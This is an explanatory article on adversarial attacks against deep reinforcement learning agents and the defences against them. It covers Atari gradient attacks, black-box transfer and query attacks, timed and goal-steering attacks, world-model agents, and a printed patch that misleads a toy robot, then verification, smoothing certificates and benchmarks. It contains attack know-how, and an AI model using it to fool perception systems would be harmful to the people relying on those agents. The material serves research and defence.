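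Researchers dispute how well the linear argument describes a real network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) by computing exactly where the straight line from an image to its altered version crosses between linear regions of a classifier. The line crossed many boundaries, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas it would have crossed none if the network were linear over the whole change. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250 per cent on average.

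This is good evidence against using ε times the sum of the absolute gradients to predict how far the output will move. The attack can still work, because the attacker only needs the output to move far enough in a harmful direction. The tests covered image classifiers, not agents, and a smaller budget leaves less room to cross boundaries. To allow for the bends, an attacker can take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, a method called projected gradient descent.

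### The first tests on trained agents

Huang and colleagues were the first to use such changes against trained reinforcement learning agents. They tested agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). Unlike DQN, TRPO and A3C adjust a policy's action probabilities directly. TRPO limits how much the policy may change in each update, and A3C learns from many copies of the game at once. All the agents used the smaller 2013 version of the DQN architecture, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units.

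For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting weights. They attacked up to three of the best, excluding any that scored below 80 per cent of the maximum. They altered every observation in an episode and averaged each result over ten episodes. The weights stayed fixed during the attacks, so any drop in return came from the altered observations.

They also compared three ways of measuring the size of a change, and set the limit for each so that changing every pixel by ε would exactly reach it.

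| What the budget limits | Limit at ε = 0.001 | Best change to a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.001 | Move every pixel by the same small amount |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.168 | Move each pixel in proportion to its weight |
| Sum of all the changes | 28.2 | Spend everything on the pixels with the largest weights |

With the first measure and ε = 0.001, the attack cut the return by half or more in many cases. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable to fairly small changes, although agents trained with TRPO and A3C were generally more resistant than those trained with DQN.

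At the same ε, limiting the sum of the changes did the most damage. The linear case suggests why. If all the weights are equal in size, the three measures allow the same shift, 28.2m. If they are unequal, an attacker who can concentrate the budget on the most influential pixels can produce a larger shift. A total of 28.2 is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. A person could see such a change, but not the changes of 0.001.

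### A quarter of a grey step

An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, spaced 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of that step, so rounding the image to 8 bits removes it. Huang and colleagues pointed out that their altered frames were identical to the originals in this format.

The attacker therefore could not deliver the change through an ordinary image file or an 8-bit video signal. They would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after it converts the pixels to fractions and before the network receives them. They would also need the network's weights to compute the gradient. Someone with that much access may have easier ways to make the agent fail. The result at ε = 0.001 is better evidence of how sensitive the network is than of what an outsider could do to it.

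Rounding offers little protection, however. An attacker can move every pixel by one full grey step, a change that is not removed by rounding to an 8-bit image. This produces an aligned shift of 110.7m, nearly four times the shift at ε = 0.001.

Attacks on a game in progress also have to be fast. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier methods for taking too long to compute or for changing frames that the agent had already stored. They argued that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need crafted inputs.

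One attack records a single episode, uses a copy of the agent's network to compute one pattern, and then adds that pattern to every frame the agent sees. On Breakout, Freeway and Pong, it reduced returns by up to 100 per cent while changing each pixel by at most about two and a half grey levels (ε = 0.01). Applying the pattern took about 0.027 milliseconds, and a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. The attacker still needs the network's weights in advance, but does not have to calculate a new gradient for each frame.

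### Attacking without the weights

A black-box attacker can compute the change for a substitute network trained on the same task, then apply it to the victim's observations. This works if crafted inputs transfer, meaning a change designed for one network also harms another.

An attack can transfer even if the two networks are not close copies. In the earlier case with equal-sized weights, let q be the share of pixels for which the substitute's weights have the same sign as the victim's. Changes to those pixels add to the shift the attacker wants, and changes to the rest subtract from it, so the total shift is (2q − 1) × εmn, where n is the number of pixels. If the signs agree on 60 per cent of pixels, the shift at ε = 0.001 is 5.6m. That is a fifth of what the attacker could achieve with the victim's own weights, but about 34 times the typical effect of random signs.

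Huang and colleagues tested substitutes trained with the victim's algorithm from different random starting weights, and substitutes trained with a different algorithm. Attacks that used the victim's own weights did the most damage, followed by attacks from same-algorithm substitutes and then those from different-algorithm substitutes. Even this last group substantially reduced returns in most games, especially with larger budgets. When the budget limited the sum of the changes, it was nearly as effective in most cases as attacks that used the victim's weights.

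Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that crafted inputs transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They crafted images of digits to fool a deep network and gave them to a linear model. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A third model, which responds to closeness to stored points, chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 54.3 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. These results support a shared linear component, but other explanations based on the features that networks learn remain possible.

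The attacker can also estimate the gradient by querying the agent. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* by slightly raising and lowering each pixel of an 84 × 84 image and recording how the agent's output changed. This took 14,112 queries per image. A version that searched mainly around influential pixels needed between about 1,200 and 6,100 queries, with weaker results at the low end of that range. The table compares the full method with the other two approaches by total reward over the first 500 frames.

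| Task | ε | No attack | Victim's weights | Substitute network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Enduro, an Atari racing game | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 |
| TORCS, a driving simulator | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 11.9 |

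Knowing the weights gave a small advantage in most of these tasks. On HalfCheetah the substitute did more damage, which is possible because a single gradient step does not find the worst change over a whole episode. In the driving test, the agent scored between 582 and 604 with random noise under the same limit, slightly more than its normal 571. That fits the arithmetic, since the noise altered the picture without pushing the output consistently in any direction.

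### How a single wrong action spreads

An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture. In Pong, a paddle that moves down at the wrong moment may end up too far away to reach the ball in time, even if all later observations are accurate. The mistake may also lead to a position that was rare in training, where the network's values are less reliable.

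Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, derived an upper limit on the resulting loss:

largest loss of return ≤ 2α / (1 − γ) × (R + γV)

Here α is the largest share of the action probability that the attacker can shift in any state, R is the largest absolute reward, and V is the largest absolute expected return without an attack. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. If R and V are both 1, an attacker who can shift at most 0.1 per cent of the probability at each step could reduce the agent's return by up to 0.4.

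The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. It is of little use for DQN, because the agent puts all its probability on one action. If an allowed change can switch that action in even one state, α is 1. With the same numbers, the limit then rises to 398, even though returns with γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1 cannot differ by more than 200.

An attacker can also alter fewer observations by attacking only when the agent's choice of action matters. In Pong, a wrong move does almost no harm while the ball is far away. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced a strategically timed attack, which subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one and alters the observation only when the difference exceeds a threshold. For DQN, the attack first converts the Q-values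 to probabilities with softmax. In the two-action Pong example, the difference is 0 if both actions have a Q-value of 0.7, and 0.66 if the value of "down" falls to −0.9.

At those moments the attack tries to make the agent take its least preferred action, not just any wrong one. Lin and colleagues tested it on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. Which training algorithm is more vulnerable may therefore depend on the attack, or on the few networks each team happened to train.

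Pan and colleagues found that timing matters even for an attacker who uses one fixed pattern. In the driving simulator, they computed patterns from a fifth of the first 60 frames and applied them to all later frames. The agent's score fell from 571 to 30 when they chose the frames in which Q-values varied most across actions, but only to 303 when they chose those in which Q-values varied least.

A series of small changes can also steer the agent to a particular state. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict future frames, used it to plan actions leading to a target state, and altered each observation so that the agent would take the next planned action. They replanned after every step. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made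 the predictions less accurate. The researchers generated the targets by playing random actions from the agent's current position, so the success rate does not show how easily an attacker could steer the agent to a particular harmful state.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave a Pong agent a new goal without changing its weights. They trained a second network to alter the agent's observations, rewarding that network whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. The altered observations led the agent to aim there. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn to accept a harmless action now if that leads to a more useful one later, which a frame-by-frame gradient attack cannot do.

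### Agents with a learned model of the world

Many newer agents have a memory and a learned model of their surroundings, called a world model. In principle, these could help an agent discount an observation that does not fit earlier ones. They also give an attacker more to corrupt, because a false observation can stay in memory after the input returns to normal.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with the *ARB4WM* benchmark. They attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which compress each camera image into a short list of numbers and combine it with a memory of earlier images. One part of the agent, the actor, uses the result to choose an action, and another, the critic, uses it to estimate future reward. The agents performed 20 simulated tasks, ten handling objects with a robot arm and ten involving movements such as walking, balancing and reaching. Without an attack, they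 succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the arm tasks and averaged 859 to 943 points out of 1,000 on the others.

The attacker had the weights and could target five things: the actor's choice of action, the actor's certainty, the critic's estimate, the contents of the memory, or the match between the model's prediction and the next observation. The researchers tried each attack as a single gradient step and as ten smaller ones. They scored the agents by the share of full performance they kept, averaged over a range of attack budgets.

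R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, kept 0.82 on the movement tasks with random noise but only 0.35 to 0.42 under the five attacks. On the arm tasks it kept 0.87 with noise and 0.47 to 0.65 under attack. Lowering the critic's estimate was the most damaging attack in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making the actor less certain was the most damaging in 28. The actor chooses the action, but the critic uses the same internal numbers, so a change that causes an error in one is likely to disturb the other.

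The attacks on memory and on the model's predictions were the most effective in only four combinations each. A world model therefore did not make these agents safe, but its memory and predictions were not usually their weakest point. The scores may still overstate the agents' robustness. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 project, WMAttack, whose automated search found stronger attacks than the ones people had selected by hand.

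Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing on four of the movement tasks. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores under random noise and under the attack on the critic.

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Attack on the critic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.442 |
| First half of the episode | 0.935 | 0.678 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.936 | 0.737 |
| Every second frame | 0.922 | 0.678 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.954 | 0.890 |
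| Every sixth frame | 0.962 | 0.940 |

Dreamer recovered most of its performance when three out of four frames were accurate. Lin and colleagues also altered a quarter of the frames, but did as much damage as an attack on every frame. They attacked at critical moments, whereas the attacks on Dreamer came at regular intervals. This timing may explain the difference, but the agents and tasks also differed, and Dreamer's memory may have helped it recover.

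Attacks in the first half of an episode did more harm than attacks in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to false information that remains in memory. It may also have a simpler cause. A simulated walker that falls early loses reward for the rest of the episode, regardless of what is in its memory.

The nonzero budgets in these timing tests ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, or about 10 to 31 grey steps. These changes would survive 8-bit rounding, but they are far larger than the 0.001 that halved many returns in the early Atari tests. The benchmark therefore does not show whether newer agents are equally sensitive to very faint changes.

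The attacks also transferred between agents. In a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, changes computed for one Dreamer agent left the others with about 23 to 45 per cent of a full score, averaged over perturbation budgets up to 0.16. The result depended strongly on which agent the changes were computed for.

### A printed picture in front of a robot

Placing a printed picture in front of a robot's camera gives an attacker less control than altering the camera's pixels in software. The picture covers only part of the view, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the image changes as the robot moves. But the attacker needs no access to the robot's software while it is running, and can change the covered pixels by large amounts.

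Pan and colleagues tried this on an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. They trained it with DQN to drive around an enclosed area. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything. They then designed a picture to make the robot choose the action with the lowest value. To make the picture work under realistic conditions, they optimised it over many random crops, rotations, and changes of brightness and contrast.

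The attackers placed the printed picture in five positions and turned the robot to 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. With the picture directly in front, the robot chose the intended wrong action 55 per cent of the time if the attackers had used its weights, and 50 per cent if they had relied on queries. In the other positions, the rates were 33 to 48 per cent with the weights and 29 to 38 per cent with queries.

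These rates are well below what the same team achieved in simulation, but a single badly timed error can make a robot drive into a wall. The main results compare the two ways of designing the picture with each other, not with an ordinary picture of the same size, so some of the errors might have occurred with any unfamiliar object in the robot's view.

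## Why does ordinary testing miss these inputs?

Ordinary testing checks only the observations that come up while the agent plays, but an attacker can choose others. The average return over many test episodes therefore does not show how badly the agent can do under attack.

If an agent's actions were independent random tests, 120,000 of them without a mistake would give 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 3 in 120,000, or 0.0025 per cent. This bound applies only to the mix of observations in the test. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard evaluation is very inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

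The alternative to testing individual inputs is to make a claim about every input in a region, such as "for every observation that differs from this frame by no more than a set amount, the agent moves up". Formal verification tries to prove such a claim mathematically or find a counterexample. A region usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so a verifier has to analyze them all at once.

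### Bounding the output of a small network

Consider a network with one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The agent drives forward if y is above 1.6, and we want to prove that no x in the range makes it do so. This is true because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1.

Interval propagation passes a range through the network instead of a single number. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y = h₁ − h₂ therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range contains every true output, but it is too wide to rule out 1.6.

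The bound is loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. For y to reach 2, h₁ would have to be 2, which requires x = 1, and h₂ would have to be 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. In a deep network, each layer starts from the previous layer's loose ranges, so the error tends to grow.

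Splitting the input range tightens the bounds:

| Values of x | h₁ | h₂ | Bound on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |

The lower half and the two upper quarters cover the whole range, and none of their bounds reaches 1.6, which proves the claim. In the upper half, the bound exceeds the true value by twice the width of the piece, so halving a piece also halves the error.

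Splitting also works on larger networks, because their outputs cannot change arbitrarily fast. The largest ratio of change in output to change in input is called the Lipschitz constant. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that when this constant is finite, the overestimate shrinks as the input range narrows. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that repeated splitting reaches any desired precision in a finite number of steps, although that number may be enormous.

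Splitting can also measure how much of a region is unsafe. Suppose the rule were that y must stay below 0.5. The agent obeys it in the first quarter of the range, except at the very end, and breaks it in the other three quarters. The adversarial rate, the share of the region where the agent breaks the rule, is then 75 per cent.

### Agents that never collided in testing

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary testing with verification on the same agents. In their grid task, Jumping World, an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a target and must avoid randomly placed obstacles. It observes eight numbers: its two coordinates, four sensor readings that show whether there is an obstacle in each direction, and the target's two coordinates. Random noise shifts the agent's reading of its own position by up to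 half a cell.

The safety rule forbids the agent from moving in any direction where a sensor detects an obstacle. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's exact position, so a well-behaved agent would obey it regardless of noise. Because the moves are predictable, an agent with an adversarial rate of zero could never collide.

The researchers trained 25 agents with PPO, five from each of five random seeds, which set the starting weights. They tested each agent for 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions per agent, and none collided. They then searched for violations of the rule with a verifier called ProVe, which combines interval propagation with splitting, and let the agents play from starting points near the inputs it had found. All figures in the table are percentages.

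| Seed | Episodes successful | Collisions in ordinary tests | Adversarial rate | Collisions when started near the inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 91 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 93 | 0 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 94 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.1 |

The unsuccessful episodes ended in endless loops, not collisions. The success rates are slightly puzzling because Corsi and colleagues also say they kept only agents that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

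Corsi and colleagues define the adversarial rate as a percentage, so a rate of 0.09 means that the agent breaks the rule in about 1/1,100 of the region, not 9 per cent of it. The same table lists a rate of 1.69 for another task, which would be impossible if the rates were fractions.

Violation rates of 0.09 and 0.05 per cent are small, but not small enough to explain why the tests found nothing. If 120,000 actions had sampled the region evenly, these rates would have produced about 108 and 60 violations respectively. Across all 25 agents, the total would have been about 2,160. The rule applies only when an obstacle is nearby, but even if it applied to only a tenth of the actions, there should have been over 200 collisions.

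Corsi and colleagues describe their ordinary test as random sampling from the entire state space but, judging by these numbers, play seems to have covered the verified region very unevenly. An agent heading for a target visits some combinations of position, obstacles and target much more often than others. The noise may also matter. The researchers call it Gaussian, which would put most readings near the middle of a cell, whereas the verifier gives the edges as much weight as the middle. More episodes of the same kind would therefore be an inefficient way to find the failures.

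### Different agents fail in different places

Corsi and colleagues repeated the comparison on a harder task, in which a TurtleBot 4 robot navigates without a map. It receives 15 distance readings from a laser sensor and two numbers that locate the target. These agents collided in 1 to 2 per cent of cases in ordinary tests, and in 17 to 23 per cent near the inputs that the verifier found. With TD3, a different training algorithm, the collision rate near such inputs rose to between 12 and 34 per cent, so the problem is not specific to PPO.

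The unsafe inputs were largely specific to each agent. When the researchers started four navigation agents near the unsafe inputs they had found for another, the four collided on average only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. On the grid, five agents that differed only in their random seeds also had unsafe regions in different places, although none had collided in testing.

This result and the finding of Huang and colleagues that crafted changes transfer between agents can both be true. A transferred attack alters every observation in a direction that often harms both networks, whereas this test only started the second agent near a point where the first had failed. The same direction of change can harm two agents even if their unsafe regions are in different places.

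Corsi and colleagues infer from the differences between seeds that unsafe inputs are an inherent property of the network's function and do not come from the environment. The maps support this explanation for where the failures are, but they are weaker evidence about why every agent has some, because all the agents shared a task, a training method and a network design.

The unsafe regions also moved during training. The researchers mapped one agent's adversarial rate in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid after 440, 460, 480 and 500 updates. Over those 60 updates, the rate fell from 0.069 to 0.029 in one cell of the bottom row and rose from 0.003 to 0.033 in the rightmost cell of the second row. The four versions had nearly the same ordinary performance.

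Each new version of an agent therefore needs its own safety check, even if the score has levelled off. Corsi and colleagues also warn that repairing one unsafe region could open another, perhaps endlessly. This is a conjecture, because they observed the regions moving during normal training but did not try to repair any.

### Why exact verification scales badly

The Jumping World network has two hidden layers of 32 units and 1,476 weights. DQN has over a thousand times as many weights and a far larger input, with 28,224 values. Splitting the range of each value in half once would divide the input space into 2^28,224 pieces, or about 10^8,496.

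The best verifiers avoid this by splitting on the hidden units instead. In the small network above, h₁ is always 2x, and only h₂ can be on or off. When h₂ is off, x is at most 0.5, so y = 2x is at most 1. When h₂ is on, y = 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. These two cases are enough to prove the exact upper limit because the verifier keeps y in terms of x, which lets the 2x terms cancel. In a larger network, the verifier replaces each undecided unit with straight lines that bound it from above and below, and splits the unit into on and off cases only if those bounds are too loose.

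Each hidden unit that the perturbation could turn either on or off can double the number of cases to check. DQN has 21,632 hidden units. A small perturbation budget leaves most of them fixed on or off, but a larger one leaves more undecided. Verification is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Measuring the adversarial rate exactly is even harder, because one counterexample is not enough to determine it.

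In practice, verifiers do much better than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems ranged from an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 13,000 weights to an image classifier with 138 million weights.

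A tool that can handle networks of these sizes cannot necessarily verify every property of them. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. In another set of 60 problems, the organisers deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, even though training had made those networks easier to verify. A proof can also be wrong if the program that produces it has errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, though the winner did so only once.

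Agents are also harder to verify than image classifiers, because each proof covers one image and an agent makes a new decision at every step. At 100 seconds per decision, a typical time limit in the competition's image problems, checking 2,000 decisions would take about 56 hours. Those proofs would cover only the frames from one episode. If the agent took one different action, it would receive different frames, which would need their own proofs.

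### A guarantee for a whole episode

A certificate for an entire episode gives a lower limit on the average return under any attack within a stated budget, without checking every decision. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) compute such certificates by policy smoothing, which adds random noise to everything the agent observes. An attacker's small change is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can shift the likely outcomes of an episode only by a limited amount.

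The method works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every number in every observation.
2. Let the agent play 10,000 rounds with this noise and record the returns.
3. For each possible return, estimate how often the agent reaches it, and lower the estimate slightly to allow for sampling error. Call the result p.
4. Calculate how far an attacker with total budget τ (tau) could reduce p.

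The last step uses the formula

probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The budget τ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole episode, and the attacker can divide it among the steps in any way.

Suppose an agent wins a one-round game of Pong with a probability of at least 0.95 when there is noise but no attacker. The formula gives these guarantees:

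| Attack budget divided by noise (τ/σ) | Guaranteed probability of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.09 |

More noise strengthens the guarantee against a given budget, but it also makes the agent play worse, which lowers p. Wang and colleagues reduce this trade-off with a training method that widens the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the method at best doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0 (with σ = 0.4 and five frames per observation). Gains on Atari were smaller, and for all methods the certified return falls quickly towards zero as the budget grows.

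The Atari budgets are also small for a whole episode. For Pong, the clearest gains came with budgets between about 0.04 and 0.25, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 image by 0.001 uses up 0.084. The squares of these amounts add up across images, so a budget of 0.25 covers this change in about nine images. The attacks of Huang and colleagues altered every observation in an episode, so a certificate of this size does not rule them out.

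The certificate covers only the average return of the noisy agent, and it does not apply to the same agent without noise. It does not guarantee a good result in any particular episode, so an agent with a good certified average could still crash occasionally. It holds only with high statistical confidence because it is estimated from a sample of games.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, address that last problem by certifying a score that counts bad outcomes more heavily, roughly the average return minus a penalty for how much the returns vary. Their guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence, but the derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the initial state. They argue that such a change affects everything that follows, but the guarantee may not hold if the attack continues throughout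 the episode.

### How weak attacks make a defence look sound

A certificate gives a lower bound on the average return under any attack within the budget, while an attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it achieved. Wang and colleagues found that their agents scored well above their certificates under two gradient-based attacks. The certificates may be conservative, which would explain part of the gap. But the attacks also used their budget from the first step onwards, and they might have done more damage if they had saved it for the moments when an error would do the most harm.

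A defended agent may survive a weak attack because the defence works, or because the attack missed the inputs that would have succeeded. Results are also hard to compare between papers because researchers often use their own attacks, budgets and scoring. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduces a shared benchmark to make these choices uniform. It runs each agent with every combination of attack and defence, at five budgets from 0 to 0.05. The score is the agent's return across those budgets divided by its return with no attack and no defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

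The first results cover six agents, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence), for a total of 192 combinations with 600 episodes each. The agents either land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a simulated highway. The table shows some of the results for DQN and for SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the ten-step attack is projected gradient descent. Smoothing averages the last three observations, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones.

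| Agent and task | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, landing | One step | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| DQN, landing | Ten steps | 0.848 | 0.871 | −2.019 |
| SAC, landing | One step | 0.967 | 0.970 | −0.633 |
| SAC, landing | Ten steps | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| SAC, highway | Ten steps | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |

The one-step attack did little harm to the SAC landing agent, but the ten-step attack cut its score to 0.590. A researcher who ran only the one-step attack would conclude that the agent hardly needed a defence. For DQN, the one-step attack did more harm, perhaps because the benchmark gives each of the ten steps a tenth of the budget. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the final change falls short of the limit, whereas the one-step attack always uses the full amount. A fair evaluation therefore has to try several attacks and report the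 worst result for each agent.

Some defences in the benchmark also did more harm than the attacks. The detector turned the landing agents' positive returns into negative ones. Smoothing almost halved the score of the highway SAC agent, which the attacks had not harmed, though Mohan and colleagues describe this defence as consistently strong.

High scores under attack can also mislead. Without a defence, the PPO landing agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, but only because it landed poorly to begin with and the disturbances happened to help. The PPO highway agent scored exactly 1.000 in every combination in the published table. It may have learned to act in much the same way whatever it observes. That would make it immune to false observations, but not necessarily a good driver.

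RoAd-RL makes comparisons fairer, but it is not yet a demanding test. It has no black-box attacks or certificates yet, and its three random seeds vary the test episodes, not the agents' training. Its attacks also calculate their changes from the agent's network alone, ignoring the defence that will process the altered observation. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could plan for its averaging, so the score of 0.752 may be too high.

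## Would more weights or more training data make the agent safer?

More weights or more training data might make the agent safer, but neither is enough. A network with too few weights cannot fit noisy training data smoothly, so small changes to its input can change its output a lot. A larger network can be smooth, but training may not make it smooth. In one experiment, the larger agents broke a safety rule more often than the smaller ones. Learning to withstand crafted inputs can also require far more examples than ordinary learning, and an agent does not necessarily get them by playing for longer.

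### The law of robustness

DQN has 1.69 million weights, too few to set the action for every possible observation independently. If this shortage caused its failures, a larger network would fix them. The strongest theoretical support for this idea concerns the network's Lipschitz constant. When that constant is small, a small change to an observation cannot change the output much.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with few weights for its training data must have a large Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are n training examples, each a list of d numbers with a noisy label, and the model has p weights. If the model fits the labels to below the noise level, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

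Lipschitz constant ≥ C √(nd/p)

where C depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits. A model generally needs about n weights to fit n labels at all. To fit them smoothly, it needs about d times as many.

The noise level is the error of a model that has learned only the true pattern. If each label is a true value plus a random error with variance 0.04, such a model has an average squared error of about 0.04. The law covers only models that get below the noise level on the training examples, which requires fitting some of the random errors too.

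The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- That distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
- The weights have a limited size, and a small change to them makes only a small change to the function.

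Under the law, the number of weights needed for a smooth fit depends on the number of training examples times the dimension, not on the number of possible observations. An agent with more examples to fit therefore needs more weights.

### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof is easiest to follow when every label is +1 or −1 at random and the model has to match them all. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data is drawn, has to return +1 for about half the examples and −1 for the rest. But isoperimetry keeps a smooth function close to its average, and the average cannot be close to both values. So at least one of the two values is rare, and the function returns it on a given example with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). About half the examples need that value, so the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in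 the exponent.

A model can represent many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. If we round the weights finely enough that the rounding barely affects the output, p weights give about e^p different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most

e^p × e^(−nd/L²) = e^(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p, which gives the law.

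The law is close to the best possible. One can build what is essentially a smoothed lookup table by storing all n examples with their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and placing a smooth bump on each example, with height equal to its label. If the examples are far enough apart, the sum of the bumps fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant.

### Estimates for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist crafted changes. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count would allow.

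| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Numbers per image | 784 | about 200,000 |
| Effective dimension assumed | 15 to 150 | about a hundredth of the numbers per image |
| Weights the law calls for | 10^6 to 10^7 | 10^10 to 10^11 |
| Weights in robustly trained networks | 2 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 | 10^8 to 10^9 |

On MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 per cent to 90 per cent at around 200,000 weights, and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. The law's estimate of the number of weights needed is somewhat high, but much closer than the old rule of one weight per example. For ImageNet, the estimate suggests that robust classifiers may not exist yet because today's networks are too small.

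Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. They cite another estimate of about 40 for that dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million weights. Existing networks already have that many. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under attack, while the law is about training error and the Lipschitz constant.

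### What the law would require of DQN

DQN's replay memory holds a million transitions. If each counts as one example, then n = 1 million, and with d = 28,224 and p = 1.69 million, the square root in the law is about 129. With an effective dimension of 50, it is about 5. Nobody has established the right dimension, and 50 is only for illustration. The right n is also unclear, because the agent goes through about 50 million transitions in full training.

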